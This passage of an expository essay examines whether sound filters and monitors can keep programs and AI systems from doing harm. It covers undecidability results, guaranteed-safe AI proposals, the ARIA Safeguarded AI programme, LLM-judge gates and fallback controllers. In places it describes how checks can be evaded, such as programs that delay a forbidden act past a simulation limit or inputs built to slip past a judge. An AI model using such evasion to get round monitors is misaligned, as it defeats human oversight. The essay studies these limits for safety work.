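Pérez-Acle shows this for simulation with a family of programs that count down from a number d and perform the forbidden act at step 2d + 3. If the checker simulates a million steps, setting d to 500,000 delays the act until step 1,000,003, and a large enough d delays it past any longer limit. The same paper reports tests of a program that performs the forbidden act if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The program passed simulations of between 10 and a million steps, the longest of which covered every even number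 up to 2,000,004, but it is harmless only if the conjecture is true. A similar program that searched for a square of at least a million was caught at step 1,001, so the test does work when the violation comes early.

Blocking only confirmed harm makes more sense while the program is running. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares advance checks with execution monitors, which watch a program's security-relevant events and intervene just before a forbidden one. Its example is a rule that no program may write to the first 512 cells of memory, which stand for the boot sector of a disk. No advance check can decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, but a monitor can enforce the rule without predicting the whole run, by looking one step ahead and stopping any such write.

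A runtime monitor has to recognise the harmful act in time and have the power to stop it, and it has drawbacks that an advance check avoids. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor usually slows the program and may discover a violation arbitrarily late, when someone has to undo the work already done. If nobody can undo or intercept an act, such as sending a dangerous message over a channel the monitor does not cover, someone has to decide whether the program is safe before running it.

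### Which programs a filter must admit

Hamlen and colleagues call a policy statically enforceable if some procedure can check any program before it runs, accepting it if it satisfies the policy and rejecting it otherwise. The procedure may simulate the program for a while, but it must always stop with an answer. By this definition, the statically enforceable policies are exactly the decidable ones. For example, "halts within 100 steps" is statically enforceable, but "eventually halts" is not.

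They add that an advance check can still prevent violations of an undecidable policy by enforcing a stricter, decidable one, which they call a conservative approximation. For example, a checker could ensure that every admitted program halts by accepting only those that halt within 100 steps, though it would wrongly reject a program that halts at step 101. A conservative filter with a limit applies the same method to harm by accepting only programs that have a proof of harmlessness among the first k texts. This policy is decidable even though harmlessness is not.

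Hamlen and colleagues do not say which programs an approximation ought to accept. Refusing everything would also be a conservative approximation. Pérez-Acle adds this part by distinguishing the programs a filter may admit from those it must admit. Let P be the set of harmless programs, O the programs that the filter is obliged to admit, and A the programs it does admit. O is some part of P. The filter meets its obligations and stays sound when

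O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first inclusion requires the filter to admit everything it must, and the second requires it to admit nothing harmful. Harmless programs outside O may fall on either side.

By Theorem 4 of the paper, a filter that always stops exists exactly when some decidable set A satisfies both inclusions. A filter that may never answer for some programs exists exactly when some confirmable set A does. The proof is short, since the programs a filter admits form the set A, and a procedure that recognises the members of A is itself the filter. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definitions and does not help anyone find A, but it is useful for showing what the containment proof depends on.

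The 2021 definition makes every harmless program obligatory, so O = P and the set A must equal P. A filter that always stops could then exist only if P were decidable, and the 2021 theorem shows that it isn't. Allowing programs to wait would not help, because P is not confirmable either. When O = P and the filter always stops, Theorem 4 is Hamlen and colleagues' result about static enforcement. Alfonseca and colleagues proved, in effect, that "does no harm" is not a statically enforceable policy.

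Once O is smaller than P, a filter may exist. In Pérez-Acle's simplest example, the only obligatory programs are those with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. There are infinitely many of these, a checker can recognise them by their form, and all of them are harmless, so A can be O itself. These programs have little practical use, but the example proves that the obstacle in the 2021 theorem does not arise for some infinite sets of obligatory programs. The remaining question is which sets those are.

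Making O smaller does not always make a filter possible. Suppose users mark each request as mandatory or optional, and the filter must admit every harmless program marked mandatory. Every harmless program also has an optional version, so the filter may refuse infinitely many harmless requests. Yet no filter can meet this requirement, because its decisions on mandatory requests would give a procedure that confirms exactly the harmless programs, and no such procedure exists. A filter can meet its obligations only if they fit inside a set that a machine can recognise and that contains nothing harmful, however many harmless requests are optional.

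The two versions of the filter can differ in which harmless programs they admit. Suppose an organisation has a generator that produces an endless series of programs, all harmless by construction, and must run every one. A waiting filter can check each program in the series and admit a submitted program when it appears there. A filter that must stop may have no way to determine whether a program that has not yet appeared will appear later. Pérez-Acle's two-instruction programs avoid this problem because a filter can identify them by their form alone.

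### Randomised filters

Suppose a filter can flip coins, and must admit harmful programs with probability zero and each obligatory program with some positive probability, however small. Pérez-Acle proves that such a filter exists exactly when an ordinary waiting filter does. If the randomised filter can admit a program, it does so after finitely many steps and coin flips. A deterministic filter can therefore try every finite sequence of flips and admit the program once one of them leads the randomised filter to admit it. It never admits a harmful program, because a finite sequence of flips that admitted one would have positive probability, which the first condition rules out. The deterministic filter may take far longer, but it admits every program that the randomised one could.

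Harm also remains undecidable if the checker may use randomness and sometimes err in either direction. Suppose a randomised checker gives the correct verdict on every program with probability at least two thirds. A deterministic program could simulate the checker's first s steps on all 2^s sequences of s coin flips, count how often each verdict appears, and increase s until one verdict appears for more than half of the sequences. This always happens eventually because the correct verdict has probability at least two thirds, and the verdict found must be correct because the wrong one never appears for more than a third of the sequences. The program would therefore be a total decider for harm, so no such checker exists.

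No algorithm can keep its probability of error below a third on every program. So when Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, that rate cannot apply to each program separately. An error rate can be very small as an average over some collection of programs, as in Pérez-Acle's tests on random ones, but that average gives no assurance about a program written to defeat the checker. A conservative filter gives the same guarantee for every program it admits, whoever wrote it.

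## What the filter presupposes: a formal account of harm and a harmless refusal

A filter admits a program p on an input x only when it has a proof of Safe(p, x). That proof guarantees that the program won't harm people only if Safe(p, x) correctly captures what harm is and how the program's outputs affect the world. Refusing to run a program must also be harmless. Both conditions hold by definition in an abstract model of programs, but either can fail when a program controls real equipment.

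### What a proof establishes

For example, a program might control an insulin pump. The specification is that the pump never delivers more than 10 units in an hour, and the world model is that each step of the pump's motor delivers 0.1 units. The program never turns the motor more than 90 steps in an hour. The pump therefore delivers at most 9 units an hour, and a checker can confirm each line of the derivation.

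This proof is conditional. If a worn motor delivers 0.12 units a step, the proof is still valid, but the patient may receive 10.8 units. If the patient is a child for whom 8 units is dangerous, the program may do harm while still meeting the specification.

| Part | In the pump example | Consequence of a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | At most 10 units an hour | The filter admits programs that do a harm the specification omits |
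| World model | 0.1 units per motor step | An admitted program can break the specification |
| Proof system | Rules of logic and arithmetic | The filter can admit a program on the strength of a false theorem |
| Proof checker | Software that tests each line | The filter can admit a program on the strength of an invalid proof |

Errors in the other direction cause only false refusals. Suppose that, in the world model, a motor step delivers between 0.08 and 0.12 units. The filter then refuses the 90-step program, even on a new pump that would deliver only 9 units, but admits a program that keeps to 83 steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends overestimating a system's possible effects in this way wherever feasible. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict exactly, it suggests a model that gives a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that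 covers every one.

They also give a bound for a model that is occasionally wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a program with a proof covering n steps keeps to the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step a second and ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92 per cent after a day and 37 per cent after 11.6 days. The bound assumes that ε holds whatever the program does, but a programmer who knows where the model is wrong can write a program that brings about those situations.

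The proof checker is easier to trust because people can write one in a few hundred lines of code. The hardware it runs on is a weaker point, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

### One clear harm, or every harm

The impossibility proof also takes harm as given. Alfonseca and colleagues represent it as an explicit operation, HarmHumans(), and Pérez-Acle likewise uses a single forbidden operation, described as "a specified event, not a model of harm". This assumption weakens the proof very little, because the proof needs only one clear case of harm and HaltHarm never produces a borderline one.

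A filter needs a much fuller specification of harm than the undecidability proof does, because the specification must cover every harm that an admitted program could do. If it forbids poisoning but not fraud, harm under that definition is still undecidable, but a filter that uses it will admit fraudulent programs.

Fox treats stating human wishes precisely enough for a machine as a problem in its own right, and cites Bertrand Russell's view that anything precise is remote from what people ordinarily mean. Machines could instead learn what people want, but Dalrymple and colleagues caution that most sources of data fit several different accounts of a person's preferences, even with unlimited data. A simple proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

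Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An incomplete specification would make a filter unsound, whereas slow checking would only make it refuse more programs.

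### The case for demanding proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the best tool people have for controlling an AI system more capable than themselves. However intelligent the system is, it cannot prove a falsehood, and checking its proofs takes only cheap hardware. AI would write programs along with proofs that they meet their specifications, and chips would run only code that had such a proof. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them find omissions.

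Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and spread it by drone. The design software would release only molecules with a proof of safety, the DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof, and the drones would not fly without one. They suggest starting with properties that are easier to specify, such as nobody being able to access a computer without valid credentials. This property would still allow some harm, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

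Dalrymple and colleagues call such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". In each, a verifier shows that a system meets a specification relative to a world model. The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, so it need not rule out harm completely. They argue that testing cannot provide such a guarantee, and point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

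"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, and a model verified against the laws of physics ranks high. The top level uses no world model, because its specifications must hold in every possible world. "Never execute the forbidden operation" is such a specification, which is why the impossibility proofs can ignore physics. The paper ranks specifications similarly, with a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context at the top.

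### Whether anyone can model the harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance lacked certain kinds of internal flaws. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the onboard computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

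Harm to people is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the data to start such a simulation, and collecting it would be a huge task. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping just a millionth of a human brain. With misinformation, we don't even know what to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context and nobody can foresee where a chatbot's answer will end up.

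A commenter on Dickson's essay is partly right that it attacks a stronger proposal than the one people had made. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires comparing sequences, not simulating bodies. But they also propose a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

The narrower guarantee is achievable, but the synthesiser will still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. A conservative filter would instead allow only sequences that biologists already have strong grounds to consider harmless. It would not need to simulate the body, but it would refuse most new medicines. Dickson's objection therefore does not rule out a sound filter, but it implies that such a filter will have to refuse many requests where the world model is poor.

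Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker has to predict the course of one plan and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything an admitted program might cause. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people challenge them.

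The accepted laws of physics may change, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that a safety proof would survive the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a clause to the specification requiring the system to stay within conditions where present theories are known to be accurate. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

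Dickson also asks how anyone can tell that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A synthesiser may have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. A filter that runs programs itself avoids part of this difficulty because it runs the same text it checks, but its operators still have to trust the hardware and any equipment the program controls.

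Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using formal verification alongside other approaches but argues that many papers claim substantially too much for it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", in effect a conservative filter.

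ARIA has since stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned call for projects that would control physical systems. A gatekeeper gives no protection against people who can run a dangerous model without it, and the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

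Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. He thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and he is moving £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where there is a strong precedent. In an earlier US defence project, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

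The programme has moved towards software, where specifications and world models are easiest to write. But ARIA attributes the move to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulties Dickson describes, so the move is weak evidence for Dickson's objection. Still, Ammann expects specifications and their assumptions to become the main thing people have to trust as AI does more of the search for proofs.

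### Rules that depend on a fallible judge

Some rules depend on a judgement that nobody knows how to formalise. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for its user. Enforcing a daily limit on payments to each recipient requires only addition, and enforcing a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access requires only a record of the withdrawal. But enforcing a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires deciding whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can do.

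Ray studies gates, which are execution monitors that allow or block each of an agent's actions. A gate can enforce a prohibition without blocking any compliant sequence of actions if it can always tell whether the actions so far, together with the proposed one, break the rule. This result assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. If a language model supplies the answers, a proof can show that the gate never lets through an email the model has flagged, but not that the model flags every email it should.

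Making the judge stricter catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Ray proves that, for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, so combining or wrapping judges cannot improve on it unless this adds information. An operator can still get a statistical guarantee by testing the judge on known violations and choosing a threshold that keeps the expected rate of misses below a target. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the tested ones, and an author trying to deceive the judge has an incentive to make them different.

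Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions. With a target of 5 per cent, the only threshold that met the requirement for each judge was one that blocked everything. This was partly because the sample contained only 35 violations, too few to certify such a low rate. In a separate test with a working agent, a gate that used a small language model as its judge blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent.

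### When refusal does harm

Blocking everything is safe only if blocking is itself harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it is, since their Control function blocks a machine by disabling it and their model assigns no harm to a disabled machine. Ray's basic theory of gates assumes that a block has no external effect, but Ray also examines blocks that change what the agent does next. Two systems that behave identically without a gate can respond differently to a block, since one may stop safely while the other attempts a new violation. In 389 paired tests of an agent, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it.

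When people depend on a machine, a filter's refusal can do harm even if the program never tries anything else. Suppose a power station fails and the grid's frequency falls from 50 hertz by 0.25 hertz a second. At 49 hertz the other generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the grid goes dark. A program proposes to start a reserve plant, which would stop the fall 2 seconds after the order. The program is harmless and comes with a proof, but the filter takes 3 seconds to check it. The reserve plant would therefore take effect 5 seconds after the failure, a second too late to prevent the blackout.

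Soundness, as defined so far, concerns only the programs a filter admits, so this filter is sound even though its delay caused a blackout. To count the harm of refusal, one can treat refusing as running a default program that does nothing. Refusal is then safe only if the default program also meets the specification in the current state of the world, which it does not on the failing grid.

There may be no option that meets the specification. If it requires that every customer keep power, but the grid can survive only by disconnecting some of them, then every decision violates the specification, including refusal. The specification therefore has to rank harms, for example by permitting a short local outage to prevent a general one.

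Ammann suggests limiting how much a program can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This sensibly avoids blaming the program for accidents that would have happened anyway. But doing nothing never adds harm by this measure, so a filter that lets the grid fail still meets the limit.

### Why a duty to respond is harder to certify

If a specification requires a response but sets no deadline, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle proves this with two programs that can be built for any machine T and input I.

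Program A receives a request with a number n and simulates T on I for n steps. If T has halted by then, A loops forever. Otherwise, A answers 0. If T never halts, A therefore answers every request, but if T halts at step s, A answers no request numbered s or higher. A procedure that could confirm compliance would also confirm that T never halts, which no procedure can do for every T.

Program B ignores the number, runs T on I, and answers only when T halts. If T never halts on I, B never answers anyone, so a procedure that could confirm violations would also confirm that T never halts on I.

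Prohibitions and duties to respond have different logical forms. A program obeys "never perform this act" if at every time it has not performed the act. It obeys "answer every request" if for every request there is some time at which it answers. A hypothetical device that could decide whether any ordinary program halts could also decide whether a program obeys any prohibition of this kind, but it could not do this for all duties to respond. That would require a stronger device, which could also decide halting for programs that use the first device.

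A filter can still admit many responsive programs, such as those whose loops all have fixed limits. It loses its safe default, though, because a silent program never performs a forbidden act but fails every duty to respond.

A deadline makes violations of a duty confirmable, because a missed deadline can be observed in finite time. "Answer within one second" is equivalent to the prohibition "never let a second pass without an answer". The duty to keep a grid above 49 hertz is also a prohibition of this kind, but refusing to act can violate it.

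Ray gives an example of a duty without a deadline, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate cannot enforce this rule without blocking some compliant agents. Once it allows a payment, it can neither retrieve the money nor make the agent confirm, and if it blocks every payment, it also stops agents who would have confirmed. A system can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both, but this works only for actions that can be delayed.

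### Fallback controllers

Where doing nothing is dangerous, engineers use a backup controller instead. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified main controller runs the equipment while a monitor watches the equipment's state. A simpler, verified controller takes over before the main one can bring the equipment too close to danger. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state because disabling its controller in traffic would be unsafe. Ammann also plans for systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and for a certificate that covers their combined behaviour.

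Let R be the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the equipment safe. The equipment starts in R. At each check, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge only if, according to the world model, every state that could arise before the next check is also in R. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. The equipment is therefore always in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.

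This argument requires only a limit on how much the main controller's program can change between checks, not a proof about the program itself. Like other runtime monitors, the monitor checks only a short way ahead, so undecidability is not an obstacle.

On the failing grid, suppose the backup disconnects a block of customers and stops the fall within half a second, and the monitor reads the frequency every tenth of a second. Waiting for the next reading and then stopping the fall can take 0.6 seconds, during which the frequency can fall by 0.15 hertz, so the backup must take over at the first reading of 49.15 hertz or lower. This happens about 3.4 seconds after the failure. The grid is still running when the reserve plant starts to help after 5 seconds, and the operator can then reconnect the customers.

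If the main controller could double the rate of fall by shutting down another plant, the threshold would have to be 49.3 hertz, and the backup would have to disconnect more customers. A more powerful main controller therefore leaves less room for error, or possibly none. The main controller must also be unable to deceive the monitor or disable the backup.

The backup cannot rely on the same assumptions as the main controller, because it may have to act when those assumptions have failed. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup fewer rules to satisfy and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

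How hard it is to build the backup depends on how the system can safely stop. A program that only returns answers may be able to return an approved dummy output instead, and a car can often pull over. An aircraft cannot stop safely in the air, so its backup must keep flying, find a runway and land, and someone must prove that it can do this from every state in which it might have to take over.

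## Harmless programs that every filter refuses

The reduction from halting shows that a sound filter refuses at least one harmless program. It must refuse infinitely many, and for any given filter, one of them is easy to write down.

### Infinitely many false refusals

Suppose a sound filter refused only 12 harmless programs. A second filter could admit those 12 and every program the first filter admits. It would eventually admit every harmless program and no harmful one, so it would confirm harmlessness, which no procedure can do. The same argument works for any finite number, so, as Pérez-Acle concludes, every sound filter refuses infinitely many harmless programs.

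The filter refuses infinitely many harmless programs that differ in more than their layout. A filter could refuse infinitely many programs just by refusing one program and every copy of it with extra blank lines. But the set of harmless programs without blank lines is not confirmable either, so the same argument shows that the filter refuses infinitely many of those.

Any given harmless program, however, can be admitted by some sound filter. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) makes the corresponding point about halting testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are never wrong when they answer "yes" or "no". If a tester answers "I don't know" for some program, a second tester can store the right answer for that program and otherwise copy the first. The second tester leaves one fewer program undecided, but infinitely many remain. A filter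 can likewise admit a particular harmless program by keeping it on a list, but whoever writes the list needs some reason to believe that the program is harmless.

### A program that searches for its own certificate

Pérez-Acle's recipe for a false refusal works on any sound filter. It uses the filter's own procedure Check to build a program q:

```
q, on input x
    for c = 1, 2, 3, ...
        if Check(q, x, c) = TRUE
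            perform the harmful act
```

A program can refer to its own text by a standard technique, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes precise. Roughly, q contains a template of its text with a gap, and it starts by filling the gap with a copy of the template.

If a certificate for q exists, q will find it, because q tries every text in turn, and will then do harm. The filter has then certified a harmful program, so it is not sound. A sound filter therefore has no certificate for q. Without one to find, q searches forever and does nothing else, so it is harmless, but the filter never admits it.

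If the filter stops after k attempts, the program that runs the filter on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict is another harmless program that the filter refuses. Because this program stops, anyone can confirm that it is harmless by running it in a sealed simulation. A filter with a large enough limit could do the same and admit the program.

The text of q consists of Check plus a fixed amount of other code. If Check is n bits long, q is n + O(1) bits long, where O(1) stands for a number that does not depend on the filter. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple filters, the other code was 938 to 949 characters long. A more elaborate filter also has such a program, but the program is longer.

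In principle, a filter can be complete for programs up to about its own length. Valmari cites the matching result for halting, which is that the smallest tester that is right about every program of up to n bits is itself n bits long, give or take a constant. For harm, the filter needs to store only the number of harmful programs of up to n bits, which fits into n + 1 bits because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits in total. The filter could then run all these programs side by side in a sealed simulation until that many had done harm, and admit any of the others. The known step limit for five-state machines serves the same purpose. But in general, nobody can compute the number of harmful programs. If the stored number is too low, the filter admits harmful programs, and if it is too high, the filter waits forever.

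### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

People who know that a filter is sound can follow the argument about q and conclude that q is harmless, although the filter cannot certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) derives from this difference a general theorem that no accurate and trusted AI system has human-level reasoning. A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain. A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. The system has human-level reasoning if it can solve, with probability above zero, every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

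The main task is to determine whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system, A, always finishes. A program called Gödel_program calls A to check whether Gödel_program always halts. It loops forever if A answers yes, and otherwise returns 0. An accurate A cannot answer yes, so the program returns 0. Anyone who trusts A can give this short proof that the program halts, but A has to abstain.

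If A sometimes runs forever, a program that waits for A's answer may never finish. The general version of Gödel_program avoids waiting by taking as input a program P and a purported complete record of A's run on P. It first checks whether the record is genuine, which takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that P always halts, Gödel_program runs P on this same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. When A is accurate, Gödel_program always finishes.

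Suppose some run of A ended in the verdict that Gödel_program always halts. Someone could give Gödel_program its own text and the record of that run. Its output would then have to be the word "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. So no run of A ends in that verdict, even if A makes random choices.

The theorem also holds for harmful acts, provided that A always stops and does no harm while it runs. It holds for planning too, because we can treat a program's configurations as positions and its steps as moves, then ask whether any sequence of moves reaches a halt. If the question is whether a program halts within T steps, there is a program with a short proof that it does not, but A must abstain on it unless A runs for almost T steps.

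The problem remains even if the system is allowed some inaccuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that answers "halts" with a probability that only has to be within 0.25 of the program's real probability of halting. For every such system that always stops, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

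Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that this sentence is true, and so have mathematical insight that no machine has. A common objection, dating back to Turing, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

Panigrahy and Sharan compare people only with systems that people already trust, not with every possible machine. This trust provides the premise that A is accurate. Without that premise, people cannot use the human proof to show that Gödel_program halts.

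The result is therefore narrower than "human-level reasoning" suggests. The people don't need to reason better than A to succeed, because they have a premise that A lacks. One can also reverse the roles. Suppose a program asks a committee of mathematicians whether it always halts, and loops forever if they say yes. Suppose also that the committee always replies and is never wrong. An AI system that assumes this can prove that the program halts, but the committee cannot say so without making a mistake. By the same standard, the committee fails to match the AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

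No one would miss q itself either, since it produces nothing. A sound filter would have to refuse a harmless payroll program that ran q in the background, but the program would do the same work without q.

Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that general-purpose systems may well make calls to themselves, so that self-reference would arise without anyone contriving it. A more mundane case is a scheduler that submits each incoming program to the filter and runs the ones the filter admits. If the filter is sound, the scheduler never does harm, but the filter cannot certify this for every input. When the incoming program is q, the scheduler does harm exactly if q has a certificate. A proof that the scheduler is harmless on that input would therefore show that q has no certificate and so is harmless. But that proof would itself give q a certificate. Operators can avoid the problem by treating the scheduler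 as a trusted part of the filter, though a similar difficulty arises for a system that has to approve its own successor by proof.

### Adding the filter's soundness as an axiom

Let F₀ be a sound filter and q₀ the program that searches for an F₀ certificate for itself. Operators who trust F₀ can build a stronger filter, F₁, by adding to the proof system the axiom that every program with an F₀ certificate is harmless. If all the axioms of F₀ are true, the new axiom is true too, and F₁ is also sound.

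F₁ can now prove that q₀ is harmless. If q₀ had an F₀ certificate, it would find the certificate and do harm. But by the new axiom, no program with an F₀ certificate does harm. So q₀ has no F₀ certificate, and its search never ends.

But F₁ also has a checking procedure, so there is a program q₁ that searches for an F₁ certificate for itself. F₁ refuses q₁ for the same reason that F₀ refused q₀. Adding the axiom that F₁ is sound produces a filter F₂ that admits q₁ but refuses q₂, the program that searches for an F₂ certificate for itself.

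| Filter | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| F₁, which assumes that F₀ is sound | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| F₂, which also assumes that F₁ is sound | Admits | Admits | Refuses |

A single filter could use every axiom in this series and admit q₀, q₁, q₂ and all their successors. But it would still be one program with a finite text, so it would refuse its own self-searching program. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about training a new version of A to handle the old Gödel_program, since the new version would have a new Gödel_program that it could not handle.

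A sound filter can assume that an earlier filter is sound, but it cannot assume this about itself. We therefore cannot end the series with an axiom stating that every program the new filter certifies, using this axiom if necessary, is harmless. With that axiom, the filter could repeat the proof above for its own self-searching program and conclude that the program never acts. This proof would be a certificate, so the program would eventually find it and perform the harmful act.

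Strengthening a filter is still worthwhile. Each step admits more than one extra program, because F₁ can also certify the scheduler that runs whatever F₀ admits.

### The claim of an arbitrarily small error rate

Even if a filter wrongly refuses infinitely many harmless programs, they could still be a tiny share of all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues cite two works on approximate solutions to the halting problem for their remark about an arbitrarily small error rate. Neither work supports such a rate for a conservative filter.

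The earlier of the two comes from *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler. They call a language dense if the programs that compute the same function as any given program make up at least some fixed share of all programs, once the programs are long enough. For these languages, they study algorithms that always answer "halts" or "runs forever" for a program and its input, and count the wrong answers at each size.

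In a dense language, for any error rate above zero, some algorithm achieves it at infinitely many sizes. But there is also a single error rate above zero that every algorithm reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes.

Valmari gives a version of the algorithm behind the favourable half of this result. Suppose the target error rate is 10 per cent, and the share of programs that halt at each size is rounded down to a multiple of 10 per cent. There are only 11 possible rounded values, so at least one recurs at infinitely many sizes. If the smallest value that does so is 40 per cent, then from some size onwards the true share never falls below 40 per cent.

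The algorithm simulates all programs of the given size side by side until 40 per cent of them have halted, then answers "runs forever" for the rest. At infinitely many sizes, the share of programs that ever halt is between 40 and 50 per cent, so fewer than 10 per cent of the answers are wrong. The proof establishes that a suitable threshold exists but gives no way to find it or to tell at which sizes the algorithm does well.

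The algorithm errs only by answering "runs forever" for programs that halt. HaltHarm does harm when its machine halts, so a filter that relied on this algorithm would admit harmful programs. Köhler and colleagues prove that one can always arrange for the errors to be of this kind.

*A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu, 2018) describes an algorithm that errs in the same direction. It runs a program up to a time limit and, if the program is still running, declares that it will never halt. Calude and Dumitrescu set the limit so that slower halting programs have a total probability of at most, for example, 1 per cent. This figure is a share of the programs that halt, not the chance that a program still running at the limit will halt later.

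It also depends on a probability distribution that the user chooses. In Calude and Dumitrescu's main example, program number x has a weight proportional to 2^(−x)/t if it halts after t steps, so slow programs count for little. They propose testing the distribution against a sample of halting programs, which is sensible for ordinary programs but not for programs written to outlast the limit.

### How the language affects the count

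The halting problem is undecidable in every ordinary programming language, but the share of difficult programs varies greatly between languages. According to Valmari, Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that with one way of numbering programs, no tester that is never wrong can resolve more than a tiny share of them, while with another, almost all of them are easy.

Valmari illustrates the easy case with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++; otherwise it halts at once. People can still write every C++ program in this language by adding spaces, but almost all texts of a given length halt immediately, and a tester can recognise them by counting spaces. Similarly, in real languages, if a text that does not compile counts as a program that does nothing, a checker can settle almost every text by looking for syntax errors.

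*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a less obvious example. The paper covers Turing machines that have a tape with a left end and stop if they move off it. In a large machine with randomly chosen instructions, the first several steps usually lead to states that the machine has not used before. Each new state is equally likely to send the machine left or right, so it moves like a random walk, and a random walk that starts at the end of the tape will eventually step off it with probability 1. As the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off before they repeat a state or halt approaches 100 per cent. A checker can identify these machines by simulating each one for as many steps as it has states.

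The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions. The only easy cases left are the machines with no instruction that leads to the halting state, a much smaller class. Their share among machines with n states is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent, as n grows. A checker that looks for such an instruction works like a filter that scans a program for a call to HarmHumans(). Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) write in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that it is still an open question whether any checker can settle almost all two-way machines.

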